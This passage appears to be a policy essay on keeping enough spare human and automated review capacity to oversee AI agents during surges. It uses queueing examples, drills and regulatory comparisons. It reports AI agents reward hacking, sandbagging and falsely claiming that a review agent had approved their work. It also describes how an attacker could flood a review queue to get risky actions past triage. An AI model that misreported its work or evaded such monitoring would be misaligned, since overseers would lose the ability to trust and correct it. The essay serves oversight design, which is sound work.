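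The experiments so far provide little evidence of how large this effect is. METR's transcripts come from models that are now old, many of which reasoned openly about cheating, and most of the sandbagging came from models that had been told to sandbag. According to OpenTools, the auditor that caught 98% of the reward hacking was GPT-5, one of the older models in the test. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests a company doesn't always need its newest model to catch ordinary cheating. But Rosu and Wang cite research in which auditing systems like those now in use largely failed against models that had been trained to resist them.

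If the new model audited its own work, the auditor would be as capable as the agents it reviews, but it may share their blind spots, as GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to in the Hugging Face investigation. Hall and Thompson are only beginning to study whether models favor others from the same company. An older model, or one from another developer, would be more independent but may understand less. It seems sensible to run both and have people review their disagreements, though these would probably become more frequent after a jump, giving people more to review.

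Companies should also record the automated reviewer's verdicts where agents can't alter or invent them. In Zhang's study, some coding agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work.

A company can rely on automated reviewers most when a surge consists of familiar cases, such as when the company doubles its number of agents or a monitor update produces thousands of similar false alarms. It should rely on them much less after a capability jump, until people have checked a good sample of their decisions on the new model. Because human and automated slack fail for different reasons, a small human reserve may be more useful alongside automated reviewers than its size suggests. Six people on call could handle 36 cases an hour, enough to cover the extra 20 or so that the weakened auditor sends them.

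### Keeping the reserve usable

One objection to slack is that idle reviewers lose their skill. This seems likely, especially for people on retainers, who might go months without opening a transcript while the agents and tools change. The remedy is regular work. If everyone on call spends one paid day a month on the ordinary queue, the cost rises from $60 to about $80 a day, and the threshold for justifying the reserve rises from surges on 0.5% of days to 0.7%. Surges on 2% of days would still easily justify it.

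Keeping reviewers attentive may be harder than keeping them trained. In research described by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that motivating people to check AI systems properly costs more as the systems make fewer mistakes. Someone who checks verdicts that are almost always right has little to gain from effort, and a manager will rarely notice if they stop trying. Better automated reviewers could therefore make the human reserve behind them more expensive.

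Bastani and Cachon's work supports using AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look. A review team can apply this by giving people the cases that automated reviewers handle badly instead of asking them to confirm every verdict. People would then practise on the difficult cases, which are the ones they are most likely to face in a surge.

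The other objection is that routine work absorbs spare capacity. Managers find something for idle people to do, the new work gets deadlines, and within a year nobody can drop it. This seriously threatens standing slack, particularly the cheap kind, in which staff do other useful work until they are needed. The Army center's 20% would stop being a reserve if analysts needed it every week to keep up with ordinary alerts, and their reports and training would suffer.

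A company can protect standing slack by deciding in advance which tasks reviewers will drop, and by hiring reviewers or improving the monitor when ordinary cases begin to use the spare hours. On-call reviewers are less exposed to this problem because they have no daily work at the company for managers to add to, but managers may start calling them in on ordinary busy days. If an on-call reviewer earns $900 for a day's work and the first hour's delay costs $1,500, adding a permanent reviewer becomes cheaper once the company needs the on-call reviewer on more than about 22% of days. By then the extra work is part of the ordinary load, and the company needs a new reserve for surges.

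## Deciding in advance what slows or stops when reviewers fall behind

A big enough surge can exceed any reserve. Even with 18 people on call, the example team would be about 70 reviewers short on the worst day or two of the year. If the company has no rule for that situation, what happens to the waiting cases will depend on the software's default settings or on whichever manager is available.

### Which actions should wait

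Suppose the 12 reviewers have a backlog of 864 cases, so a new case waits 12 hours. An agent wants to change a paragraph on a help page, and a monitor has flagged the edit. If 5% of such edits are wrong and each wrong one takes $20 worth of someone's time to reverse, letting the edit through costs $1 on average. The delay would probably cost the user more, so the pipeline can fail open here.

Another agent wants to send $50,000 to a supplier whose bank details have just changed. If 5% of such payments are fraudulent and the bank can't recover the money, letting one through costs $2,500 on average, while a 12-hour delay might incur a $200 late fee. The pipeline should fail closed, holding the payment until someone reviews it, even if the supplier complains.

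Reid and colleagues would similarly let automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions, but keep human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external or novel, or where the system has low confidence.

An edit can become harder to reverse over time as other agents rely on it. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies shared files and a group chat. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for it while people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Deleting the file on the first day would have taken seconds. A rule that lets edits through without review should therefore also mark them as unreviewed, so that other agents don't rely on them, and reverse them if nobody has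 reviewed them by a set time.

### From triage to a full pause

Reid and colleagues would limit each reviewer's load and, above that limit, require the system to add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. They would track the time reviewers spend on each case as well as the age of the queue, because hurried reviews can keep a queue short.

The rule doesn't set how far behind reviewers must be before each measure starts. The example company could begin with the measures that disrupt users least. The thresholds below are illustrative and based on an assumed 72 decisions an hour.

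| Measure | Starts when the backlog reaches | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Triage by risk | Always on | Reviewers take the most dangerous cases first |
| Delay | 36 cases (30 minutes of work) | Low-priority jobs wait before they start |
| Lower volume | 72 cases (one hour) | The company halves its AI activity |
| Full pause | 288 cases (four hours) | All agents stop, except those it would be dangerous to interrupt |

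Slowing AI activity can reduce a backlog more than adding a few reviewers. If the company halves AI activity from the start of the eight-hour surge, and flags fall in proportion, 90 cases arrive each hour instead of 180. The 12 reviewers end the surge with a backlog of 144 cases instead of 864 and clear it in 12 hours instead of 72. Adding three reviewers without slowing the AI would leave a backlog of 720 cases, which would take 24 hours to clear. To keep the backlog to 144 through staffing alone, the company would need 27 reviewers, 15 more than it has. With 15 reviewers and half the AI activity, there would be no backlog.

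Waiting until the backlog reaches 72 to halve activity would do little harm. The backlog would take 40 minutes to reach that level, and about 200 cases would be waiting when the surge ended, even if delaying low-priority jobs had no effect. In a tenfold surge, halving activity would not be enough, and the full pause would begin after a little over an hour.

This comparison overstates the benefit of the intake limit, because customers may still want the postponed work. Over eight hours, the limit holds back jobs that would have produced 720 cases. If the company releases them all when the surge ends, the backlog jumps to 864, the same as without a limit. Releasing them only as reviewers have time takes the same 72 hours. This doesn't reduce the amount of review work, but the jobs wait before they start, when they can't do any harm.

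Some postponed jobs will never come back, either because an attacker sent them or because they no longer matter. *The Final Bottleneck*, a 2026 blog post about AI-written software, cites OpenClaw, an open-source agent project with more than 2,500 proposed code changes waiting. In projects like this, many changes become too outdated to use before anyone reviews them.

### A cap on admitted work

*Flow-by-Flow*, an August 2026 paper by Hiroki Naito, proposes that patent offices and similar institutions limit intake by capping the time reviewers spend in each period, for example at 100 hours a week. An institution would plot workload against error rates and set the cap below the point where errors begin to rise. Reviewers would carry unfinished work over to the next period instead of rushing it.

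This cap limits how hard reviewers work, but the backlog still grows whenever admitted work exceeds the cap. Naito proves that the backlog stays bounded if the institution also limits what it admits. Suppose admitted work never exceeds the cap by more than B hours in total over any run of consecutive periods. The backlog is either the starting backlog plus the net excess since the start, or the net excess since the queue was last empty, so it never exceeds the starting backlog plus B. If admitted work exceeds the cap on average, the backlog grows without limit.

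In the example, 12 reviewers supply 12 hours of review every hour. The halved surge requires 15 hours of review every hour, which is three more than they can supply. Over the whole surge, B is therefore 24 hours of review, or 144 cases.

By the same argument, if demand keeps growing while capacity stays fixed, the institution must admit a shrinking share of it. If demand starts equal to capacity and grows 30% a year, the institution can admit only about 27% of it after five years.

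Because some cases take longer than others, Naito also scores submissions on features that software can count, such as pages or patent claims, relative to a past median. Submissions that score high or exceed the submitter's allowance go through a slower route. An AI company could similarly use the number of tool calls or the length of a transcript, which takes no reviewer time to measure.

But people adapt to such scores. After the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. A customer whose long sessions had to wait might split them into short ones. Naito expects the score to lose its effect eventually. In simulations with assumed parameters, the whole design delays overload by a median of three years compared with adding capacity alone. That advantage mostly disappears if the design's effect on load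 fades within about six years.

### A threshold that moves with the queue

A company could also leave its agents running and let software decide more of the cases. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model when that makes sense. Each task has a risk score between 0 and 1, and the system sends it to a person if

expected cost of an AI decision ≥ cost of human review + cost of making the queue longer.

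A longer queue does more harm, so the level of risk at which a task goes to a person rises as the queue grows. That threshold falls when the AI becomes less reliable, because its decisions do more harm. But an unreliable AI also sends people more work, so Wang and Rachev prove the second result only for cases where the added harm from errors outweighs the added harm from congestion.

In their simulation, an AI decision on a task with risk s carries a penalty of 50s² in normal times and 100s² when the AI is unreliable, while a human review carries a penalty of 2. With no added penalty for the queue, people review tasks with a risk above 0.20 in normal times and above 0.14 when the AI is unreliable. If a long queue adds 6 to the penalty for each review, the thresholds rise to 0.40 and 0.28. A capability jump could easily produce both a long queue and an unreliable AI monitor. People would then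 review a smaller share of tasks than in normal times without a long queue, even though the penalty for each AI decision had doubled.

A policy that reacted to both the queue and the AI's reliability had a severe error rate of 2.5%, compared with 4.7% for one that reacted only to the queue. Their average costs were close, at 26.1 and 27.0, and both were far below the 58.4 of a fixed threshold. That threshold was probably a poor choice, since it left the five human reviewers with almost nothing to do while 41% of outcomes were severe errors. The paper also miscalculates the team's capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute (five people at 1.2 each make 6), so the exact figures deserve little weight.

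When a company decides how much risk software may handle alone, it leaves some tasks that people must review. If those tasks alone exceed reviewers' capacity on average, no threshold or other policy can keep both the queue and the risk within bounds. At 180 cases an hour, the 12 reviewers can keep up only if no more than 40% of cases require a person. Above that share, Wang and Rachev see two remedies, more capacity or less incoming work, and Naito's analysis implies the same two.

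The model does not include reviewer mistakes or attackers. Raising the review threshold during a surge lets some actions proceed that people would normally check, so an attacker could flood the queue to get a moderately risky action through without review. A fixed ceiling on the threshold would ensure that the most dangerous actions still go to reviewers.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's rule for pausing activity that staff can't clear within 30 minutes depends on time, not backlog size. According to OpenAI's technical report, the monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, and staff must then show conclusively that the alert is false.

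The new rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. On June 27, staff let a hacking test continue even though its activity was harmful. Under this rule, they would have had to show that the activity was harmless.

The rule still depended on somebody answering the page. When the report came out in August, OpenAI was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered. Without that, evaluations keep running when the responders are asleep or overwhelmed. A company also needs to know that its stop mechanism works, since an automatic shutdown reportedly failed in September.

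An order to stop also has to reach every agent. Reid and colleagues warn that when a company terminates an agent that has delegated work to others, those sub-agents may keep running unnoticed. They recommend passing the shutdown signal down the chain of delegation and giving each agent a time limit, so that any agent the signal misses will eventually stop on its own.

Meeting the 30-minute deadline also takes staff. If a surge brings 20 severe alerts an hour and each takes half an hour to check, ten reviewers have to be available at once. With only five, about half of the flagged activity would stop by default. Stopping it is safer than letting it run, but could interrupt a lot of harmless work.

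### What happened when institutions limited intake

#### N26

In October 2021, the German financial regulator BaFin limited the online bank N26 to 50,000 new customers a month. BaFin attributed the bank's weak risk management to its rapid growth (*N26 Bank GmbH*, 2021). It had already fined N26 €4.25 million for reporting many suspicious transactions late. BaFin expected slower growth to free resources for checking customers and monitoring transactions.

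The limit on new customers slowed N26's growth while the bank improved its controls. It did not reduce the existing work, since current customers kept making transactions and the bank could still add 600,000 customers a year. Sifted's *N26 growth limits lifted by German financial regulator* (2024) reports that the bank spent more than €100 million on compliance over two years and that BaFin removed the limit in June 2024.

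N26 probably lost a lot of business. BaFin had raised the limit to 60,000 by then, and N26 later signed up more than 200,000 customers a month, according to Finextra's *Lifting of BaFin restrictions boosts growth at N26*. The extra time also didn't settle matters with BaFin permanently, since it imposed new restrictions in December 2025, according to Sacra's *BaFin Measures Hinder N26 Growth*.

#### curl

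The curl project, which maintains a free data transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations, used to pay for reports of security flaws. In 2025, it received large numbers of AI-generated reports, and the share of reports that proved real fell below 5%, from more than 15% in earlier years. According to the software news site LWN, the project asked submitters to declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. Anyone the project banned could open a new account the next day.

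In January 2026, curl ended the rewards. Reports fell substantially within weeks, though the project had also moved to a different reporting website, which may explain part of the drop. But reports soon rose again. In *The pressure*, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes that they were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and that their quality was higher than ever. Ending the rewards had given people less reason to send junk, but it couldn't stop them from finding real flaws with better tools.

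The project then tried a full pause. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports in July, and postponed a software release by two weeks to leave time for the reports that piled up during the pause. This gave the maintainers a rest but did not end the surge. By late October, about ten new reports were arriving every day, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026.

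Since October 26, curl has handled only high- and critical-severity flaws in private, and it asks people to report lesser ones in public. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that more than 90% of past submissions fell below high severity, and that publishing such reports lets outsiders help assess and fix the flaws. In early December, the project also put off 25 low-severity findings from an AI scan until after its next release (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, December 5, 2026).

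It is too early to tell whether this will be enough. Unlike a pause in AI activity, curl's July pause in accepting reports did not stop the source of the danger, because the flaws were already in people's software, where attackers could find them. Similarly, an AI company that turned off its monitor's flags would shorten its review queue without reducing the danger. To do that, it has to limit the agents whose actions trigger the flags.

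#### STOC

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows each author at most five submissions for 2027. *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the limit to a flood of papers that AI has made easier to write. The two previous conferences had about 800 submissions each, and the organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC's public list shows 1,665.

A limit per author can't cap the total if the number of authors keeps growing, and most authors probably never intended to submit five papers. The limit may still have prevented a larger increase. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, tripled from about 20,000 to 60,000 despite limits of 20 papers per author and one per newcomer. Neither conference can show how many papers it would have received without a limit.

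An AI company that limits each customer's agents has the same problem if a better model makes all its customers more active at once. It also needs a limit for all customers combined.

### Pressure, floods and unseen cases

Halving AI activity for eight hours prevents 720 late cases in the example. If 5% of those are real problems that cost $5,000 each, as in the staffing calculation, the limit saves $180,000. It is worth using only if the company would lose less than that in business. Calling in 18 people from the reserve at $900 each costs $16,200, so the company should do that before it slows customers down.

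Even when a limit is worth its cost, managers will be tempted to lift it, because they see the lost business immediately, while the 36 problems it prevents are an estimate. N26 could not remove its own limit, and curl's maintainers could take July off without a sales department's approval because no company owns the project. A company that sets its own limit has neither protection, but it can at least decide beforehand who may override a pause, choose someone whose pay doesn't depend on sales, and require a written reason. OpenAI's plan includes deciding who may pause activity and who may approve restarting it.

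A rule that stops work when reviewers fall behind also gives attackers a way to shut down the service. Suppose ordinary customers produce 60 of the 180 cases an hour, rarely more than one per account, and an attacker produces the other 120 from ten accounts. If the company halves everyone's activity, ordinary customers lose half their service. If it instead pauses any account that produces more than one flagged case an hour, the attacker's cases fall to ten and the total falls to 70 an hour, which 12 reviewers can just manage.

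The attacker could respond by opening more accounts. Naito would therefore verify identities and require some of a real person's time for each submission beyond the allowance. A fee would be simpler, but a rich attacker could pay it while some honest users could not. Stenberg rejected a fee for curl partly because it would deter people who had found real flaws. Neither of Naito's measures helps much if the attacker has hijacked genuine customers' agents, since the company would be pausing the victims. The company's own security agents should be exempt from a general pause, or an attacker could flood the queue to switch them off.

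Triage creates a less visible risk. When 180 cases arrive each hour and reviewers always take the 72 that look most dangerous, nobody reads the other 108. An attacker can design a case to rank just below the cutoff, and a mistake in the ranking could hide a whole class of problems. Outsiders can at least read curl's low-ranked reports, but an AI company can't publish its customers' transcripts.

Reviewers could instead take the 65 riskiest cases each hour and spend the rest of their time on seven cases drawn at random from the other 115, with some from every rank. Over eight hours, they would read 56 cases they would otherwise have missed. If all 56 proved harmless, the company could be fairly confident that no more than about 5% of the low-ranked cases were harmful. Reviewers would have about a 70% chance of catching at least one harmful action if the lower ranks contained 20, but only a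 6% chance if they contained one. An irreversible payment should therefore still wait for a reviewer, even if triage ranks it low-risk.

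## Testing slack capacity and requiring it by rule

The example company has to test its reserve to find out how much of it could be used in a surge. Its staffing plan lists 12 reviewers on shift, with ordinary work for ten, and another 18 on call. That appears to be plenty of slack, but the plan doesn't show how many of the 18 would answer a call at 3 a.m., whether their access permissions still work, or how long they would need per case after months away.

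### Signs that reviewers are overloaded

Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers can be overloaded long before they miss a specific failure, so a company shouldn't wait for an incident to check for overload. Four of the measures they recommend tracking would suit the example team. The figures for an ordinary day are illustrative.

| Measure | Ordinary day | As overload begins | Other possible causes |
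|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest case | A few minutes | Rises hour after hour | Someone set a hard case aside |
| Time spent per case | Ten minutes | Falls | Easier cases or better tools |
| Override rate | 8% | Drifts toward zero | The automated reviewer improved |
| Share of seeded tests caught | 90% | Falls | Harder tests, or chance |

The override rate is how often people overrule the automated reviewer's recommendation. A seeded test is a known bad case that the company places in the queue to see whether reviewers catch it.

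Hurried reviews can keep a queue short, so the age of the oldest case should be read together with the time spent per case. A falling override rate is harder to interpret, because reviewers rarely override an AI assistant if it is excellent or if they have stopped thinking. Tests seeded with known errors can distinguish the two, since only reviewers who have stopped thinking will miss the errors.

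Average waiting time is a poor warning sign because it usually covers only the cases that reviewers have finished. Suppose arrivals triple to 180 an hour and the 12 reviewers take cases in order. After an hour, the finished cases have waited 18 minutes on average, but a new case will wait an hour and a half. After eight hours, the average is 2.4 hours, but a new case will wait 12 hours. If reviewers instead take the 72 riskiest cases each hour as they arrive, the average stays at a few minutes. After eight hours, that average leaves out 864 unopened cases, the oldest of which has been waiting for eight hours.

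A high completion count can mislead too, since reviewers can finish more cases by checking each one less. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams. As teams used more AI, they completed more code changes, but the number merged without review rose by 31.3%, which a manager who looked only at completed changes would have missed. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a vendor and other things may have changed in those teams.

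### What seeded tests can measure

One seeded test an hour would take about 1.4% of the 12 reviewers' time and give the company 168 results a week. That is enough to notice if the catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, but a single eight-hour surge would include only eight tests, too few to reliably distinguish a team that catches 90% of bad cases from one that catches 75%. To learn how reviewers perform in a surge, a company has to create one and use many more tests.

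The test cases should resemble real ones closely enough that reviewers can't tell them apart. The company should also include cases known to be harmless, because otherwise a reviewer who escalated everything would get a perfect score.

Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what reviewers catch with ample time and what they catch under the load of a real deployment. Suppose a company creates 100 bad cases. Reviewers with ample time catch 92 of them, and a similar group working at surge pace catches 70. The 22 extra misses are due to the load, and more reviewers might prevent them. Reviewers missed the other eight even with ample time, so catching those requires better tools or training. The test uses two groups because reviewers who saw the cases twice might remember them.

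Nobody may know the right answer for cases from the company's own history, so Reid and colleagues would have people establish it with enough time and resources. Using real cases makes the tests more realistic, but the tests miss any mistake that these careful reviewers also make, because their verdicts serve as the answer key. Neither kind of test reveals much about misbehavior that nobody has thought of yet.

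A reviewer can also reach the right verdict without understanding the case. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest sometimes asking reviewers to explain what the agents did in a finished job, why they did it, and where someone could have intervened. The company can then record how accurate the explanation is and how long it took. This seems especially worthwhile after a capability jump, when reviewers may be approving work they can no longer follow.

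### A surge drill, step by step

The example company could run an eight-hour drill at three times the usual rate.

1. Someone outside the review team collects 880 old cases with settled verdicts, hides the verdicts and dates, and prepares 80 seeded tests.
2. Each hour, software adds 110 old cases and ten seeded tests to the 60 live cases that arrive anyway. Reviewers can't tell which are which.
3. The manager on duty, who has had no warning, calls the on-call reserve once the backlog reaches the level in the company's plan. An observer records when each person finishes a first case, since logging in is not the same as being useful.
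4. After eight hours the software stops adding cases, and the observer times how long the team takes to clear the backlog.
5. The company compares the verdicts with the known answers, separately for regular and on-call reviewers and for each hour of the drill.

The drill must not endanger live work. If a dangerous live case waits too long, the software can withdraw the old cases and seeded tests at once, which would cut a backlog of 108 to about 36. Verdicts on old cases also must not reach customers, who could otherwise lose access over something their agent did in March.

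The results below are invented, but they show how a reserve can shrink between the plan and the drill.

| | Plan | Drill |
|---|---|---|
| On-call reviewers who start | 18 | 12 |
| Time until they start | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Minutes they need per case | 10 | 15 |
| Cases they decide per hour | 108 | 48 |
| Largest backlog | 108 | 576 |
| Time to clear it | 54 minutes | 9.6 hours |

Two-thirds of the reserve turned up, but they did less than half the planned work because they were out of practice. The 9.6-hour estimate is also optimistic, since it assumes the on-call reviewers would work for nearly 16 hours. If they went home when the surge ended, the regular team would need two days instead.

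The company pays the 18 on-call reviewers $16,200 for the day, about 4% of what it spends each year to keep them available. Preparing the cases costs extra. It would make sense to hold the first drill on a weekday afternoon, when problems are easy to fix, and later ones at night or on a holiday weekend, when an attacker might strike.

Drills probably make a team look better than it is. Reviewers who guess that they are in a drill may try harder, and old cases are more familiar than a new model's behavior would be. The company could make the drill harder by including transcripts from its next model's safety tests.

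A drill should also continue past the reviewer's verdict. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers have the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back its actions. Some seeded tests could use a mock agent that keeps running until somebody shuts it down, and the company would count the test as passed only then. Timing only the reviewers would miss a delay like the one at OpenAI, where a run continued for 2.5 hours after a person began reviewing it.

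### Who pays when slack is missing

A company can know how much slack it needs and still have a financial reason not to pay for it. The example company's on-call reserve costs $1,080 a day and, by the earlier estimate, prevents an average of $4,320 of harm. If the company bears all that harm, it should keep the reserve.

If customers and strangers bear 90% of the harm, for instance because an agent leaks their data, the reserve saves the company only $432 a day. Canceling it then raises profits by about $650 a day but leaves everyone together more than $3,000 a day worse off. The reserve pays for itself only if the company bears at least a quarter of the harm, or about a third once wages on surge days are included. Lawsuits, fines and lost customers shift some of the harm back to the company, but not reliably.

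The timing of surges makes it more tempting to cancel the reserve, which costs about $97,000 a quarter. If all seven of the year's surge days fall in one week, a manager who cancels the reserve can report a saving with no visible downside in three quarters out of four. A manager who changes jobs every two years may well never see that week.

### TD Bank's flat budget

Banks have to watch for money laundering, and they do it much as AI companies watch their agents. Software raises alerts about suspicious transactions, analysts review them, and the bank reports the serious ones to the authorities. Much of the harm from a missed alert falls on people outside the bank, such as the victims of drug traffickers.

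Executives at TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, followed what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets shouldn't rise from year to year. According to the charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), its corporate group spent less on US anti-money-laundering work in fiscal 2021 than in 2018, while the US bank's profits rose by about 26%. The two senior anti-money-laundering executives listed staying within the flat budget as an achievement in their annual self-assessments.

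*Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, reports that TD Bank had more than 70,000 backlogged alerts in 2018, and that analysts handled fewer than 60% within the bank's own time limits. When a senior executive raised concerns in 2019, the head of anti-money laundering proposed, among other things, finding ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements with the Justice Department but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's account.

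The bank's status reports were also misleading. The alert queue returned to "green" in 2020, after the bank added staff and overtime. But as staff cleared alerts, they identified more customers whose accounts the bank wanted to close, and the closures piled up. Until about the summer of 2019, one employee reviewed all requests to close retail accounts. From 2018 to 2021, customers awaiting closure received more than $5 billion into their accounts. An AI company could make the same mistake by adding reviewers without adding people who can act on what they find.

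The Justice Department says TD Bank also made few changes to its monitoring rules, and that almost all of them intentionally lowered the number of alerts, which cut the cost of reviewing them. The bank could have checked whether its thresholds were too high by examining transactions just below them, but it had effectively stopped doing this by early 2018 and tested only one of about 40 rules over the next five years. Between January 2018 and April 2024, its automated system did not monitor 92% of transactions by number, worth $18.3 trillion.

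Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank. The bank and its US parent pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay over $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). FinCEN assessed a further $1.3 billion penalty and imposed an independent monitor for four years. The bank regulator OCC (2024) added $450 million, restricted the bank's growth and took steps to make it pay for correcting the failures. By then the bank had nearly doubled its anti-laundering staff in six months, so it could evidently hire quickly once it had a strong enough reason.

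The TD Bank case fits the incentive argument well, because the savings appeared in every annual budget, while the penalties came about a decade after the start of the period covered by the charges. A fine that large could change how companies behave, but only if the managers setting this year's budget expect it. The case doesn't prove that more reviewers would have stopped the laundering, since analysts can't review alerts that software never raises. TD Bank's business also grew steadily, not in a sudden surge, while its controls stayed the same.

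### What existing rules require

The closest thing to a surge requirement is in British rules for online platforms. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, issued its *Draft illegal content codes of practice for user to user services* in final form in February 2025. The code recommends that large services and those with several kinds of risk set targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation. It also recommends that they provide enough resources to meet those targets, taking into account how likely outside events are to cause a significant increase in demand. Companies don't have to follow the code, but following it counts as complying with the legal duties it covers.

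The code therefore calls for capacity and mentions surges, but lets each company decide how much capacity to have. A platform that sets a slow target for reviewing content needs fewer moderators to meet it.

In June 2026, Ofcom sent Parliament a further measure for crises that threaten public safety. Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* (2026), higher-risk services should have a written plan, warning signs to monitor and a response team with senior members. When the crisis ends or after 90 days, whichever comes first, they should review how the plan worked. The text sets no staffing level and doesn't mention drills.

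In its *Crisis response protocol* (2026), Ofcom expects services to move existing moderators to the crisis rather than hire new ones, and assumes that services already have enough staff under the earlier code. This keeps costs low, but if every moderator is already busy, moving some to the crisis creates a shortage elsewhere. The measures may cover some generative AI services, but they deal with illegal content on a service, not with agents that misuse their tools.

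American stock exchanges face a stricter duty, but it applies to their computer systems. Regulation SCI, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2014, requires exchanges and certain other market institutions to make reasonable estimates of the capacity their systems need now and in the future. They must also run periodic stress tests of whether those systems can process transactions accurately and on time. The regulation doesn't set the size of the surge they must withstand, but an exchange can't comply just by having a plan. Regulation SCI has no comparable requirement for the people who review suspicious trades.

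The EU's AI Act focuses on the competence of the people overseeing AI. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to enable effective human oversight, including the ability to override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't explicitly require enough time for each case, though "support" arguably includes it. The Act comes closest to a staffing rule for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even that rule doesn't set how many cases a team must be able to handle.

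These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties cover listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so an ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside them.

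| Rule | Requires capacity? | Sets the size of a surge? | Requires a stress test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's resourcing measure | Yes, to meet the company's own targets | No | No |
| Ofcom's crisis measure | A plan and a response team | No | No |
| Regulation SCI | Yes, for computer systems | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No, mainly competence and authority | No | No |

No AI law appears to say how large a surge of review work a company must be able to handle.

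### The case against a fixed ratio

A legislator might fill this gap with a simple rule, such as requiring review capacity 50% above ordinary load. The example team, which has enough work for 10 reviewers, would need 15. Inspectors could check compliance in an afternoon, and companies would have little room to argue about what "adequate" means.

But the company could comply by raising the monitor's threshold until it flags a third fewer transcripts. Reviewers would then receive 40 cases an hour instead of 60, and ten people would satisfy the rule. The company would have cut staff and checked less of its agents' work, much as TD Bank did. A company that monitored more carefully by covering new kinds of work, as OpenAI is doing, would have to hire more people.

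A ratio would also suit some teams badly. Small teams need proportionally more slack than large ones to absorb ordinary randomness, and a threefold surge would overwhelm any team with 50% spare capacity. An inspector who only counted reviewers would treat a practised reviewer and one who hasn't read a transcript in months as equal. The rule would need constant revision as automated reviewers took over more of the work.

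Regulating the result of the drill seems better. A regulator could specify the surge, the longest acceptable delay for dangerous cases and the lowest acceptable catch rate. The surge might be three times the usual rate for eight hours, starting at a time the company doesn't choose. Each company could then decide whether to meet the standard with permanent staff, people on call, automated reviewers or a rule that slows its agents.

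This would be harder to enforce than a ratio. Companies might prepare only for the specified surge, and regulators would need people who can judge whether the seeded tests are realistic. Nobody yet has good data for choosing the numbers, so it may be sensible to first require companies to run drills and report the results, and to set minimum standards later.

The seeded tests would also have to be mixed into the 60,000 transcripts an hour that the example company's agents produce, before the monitor screens them. If the tests went straight to the reviewers, a company could pass with a monitor that flagged almost nothing.
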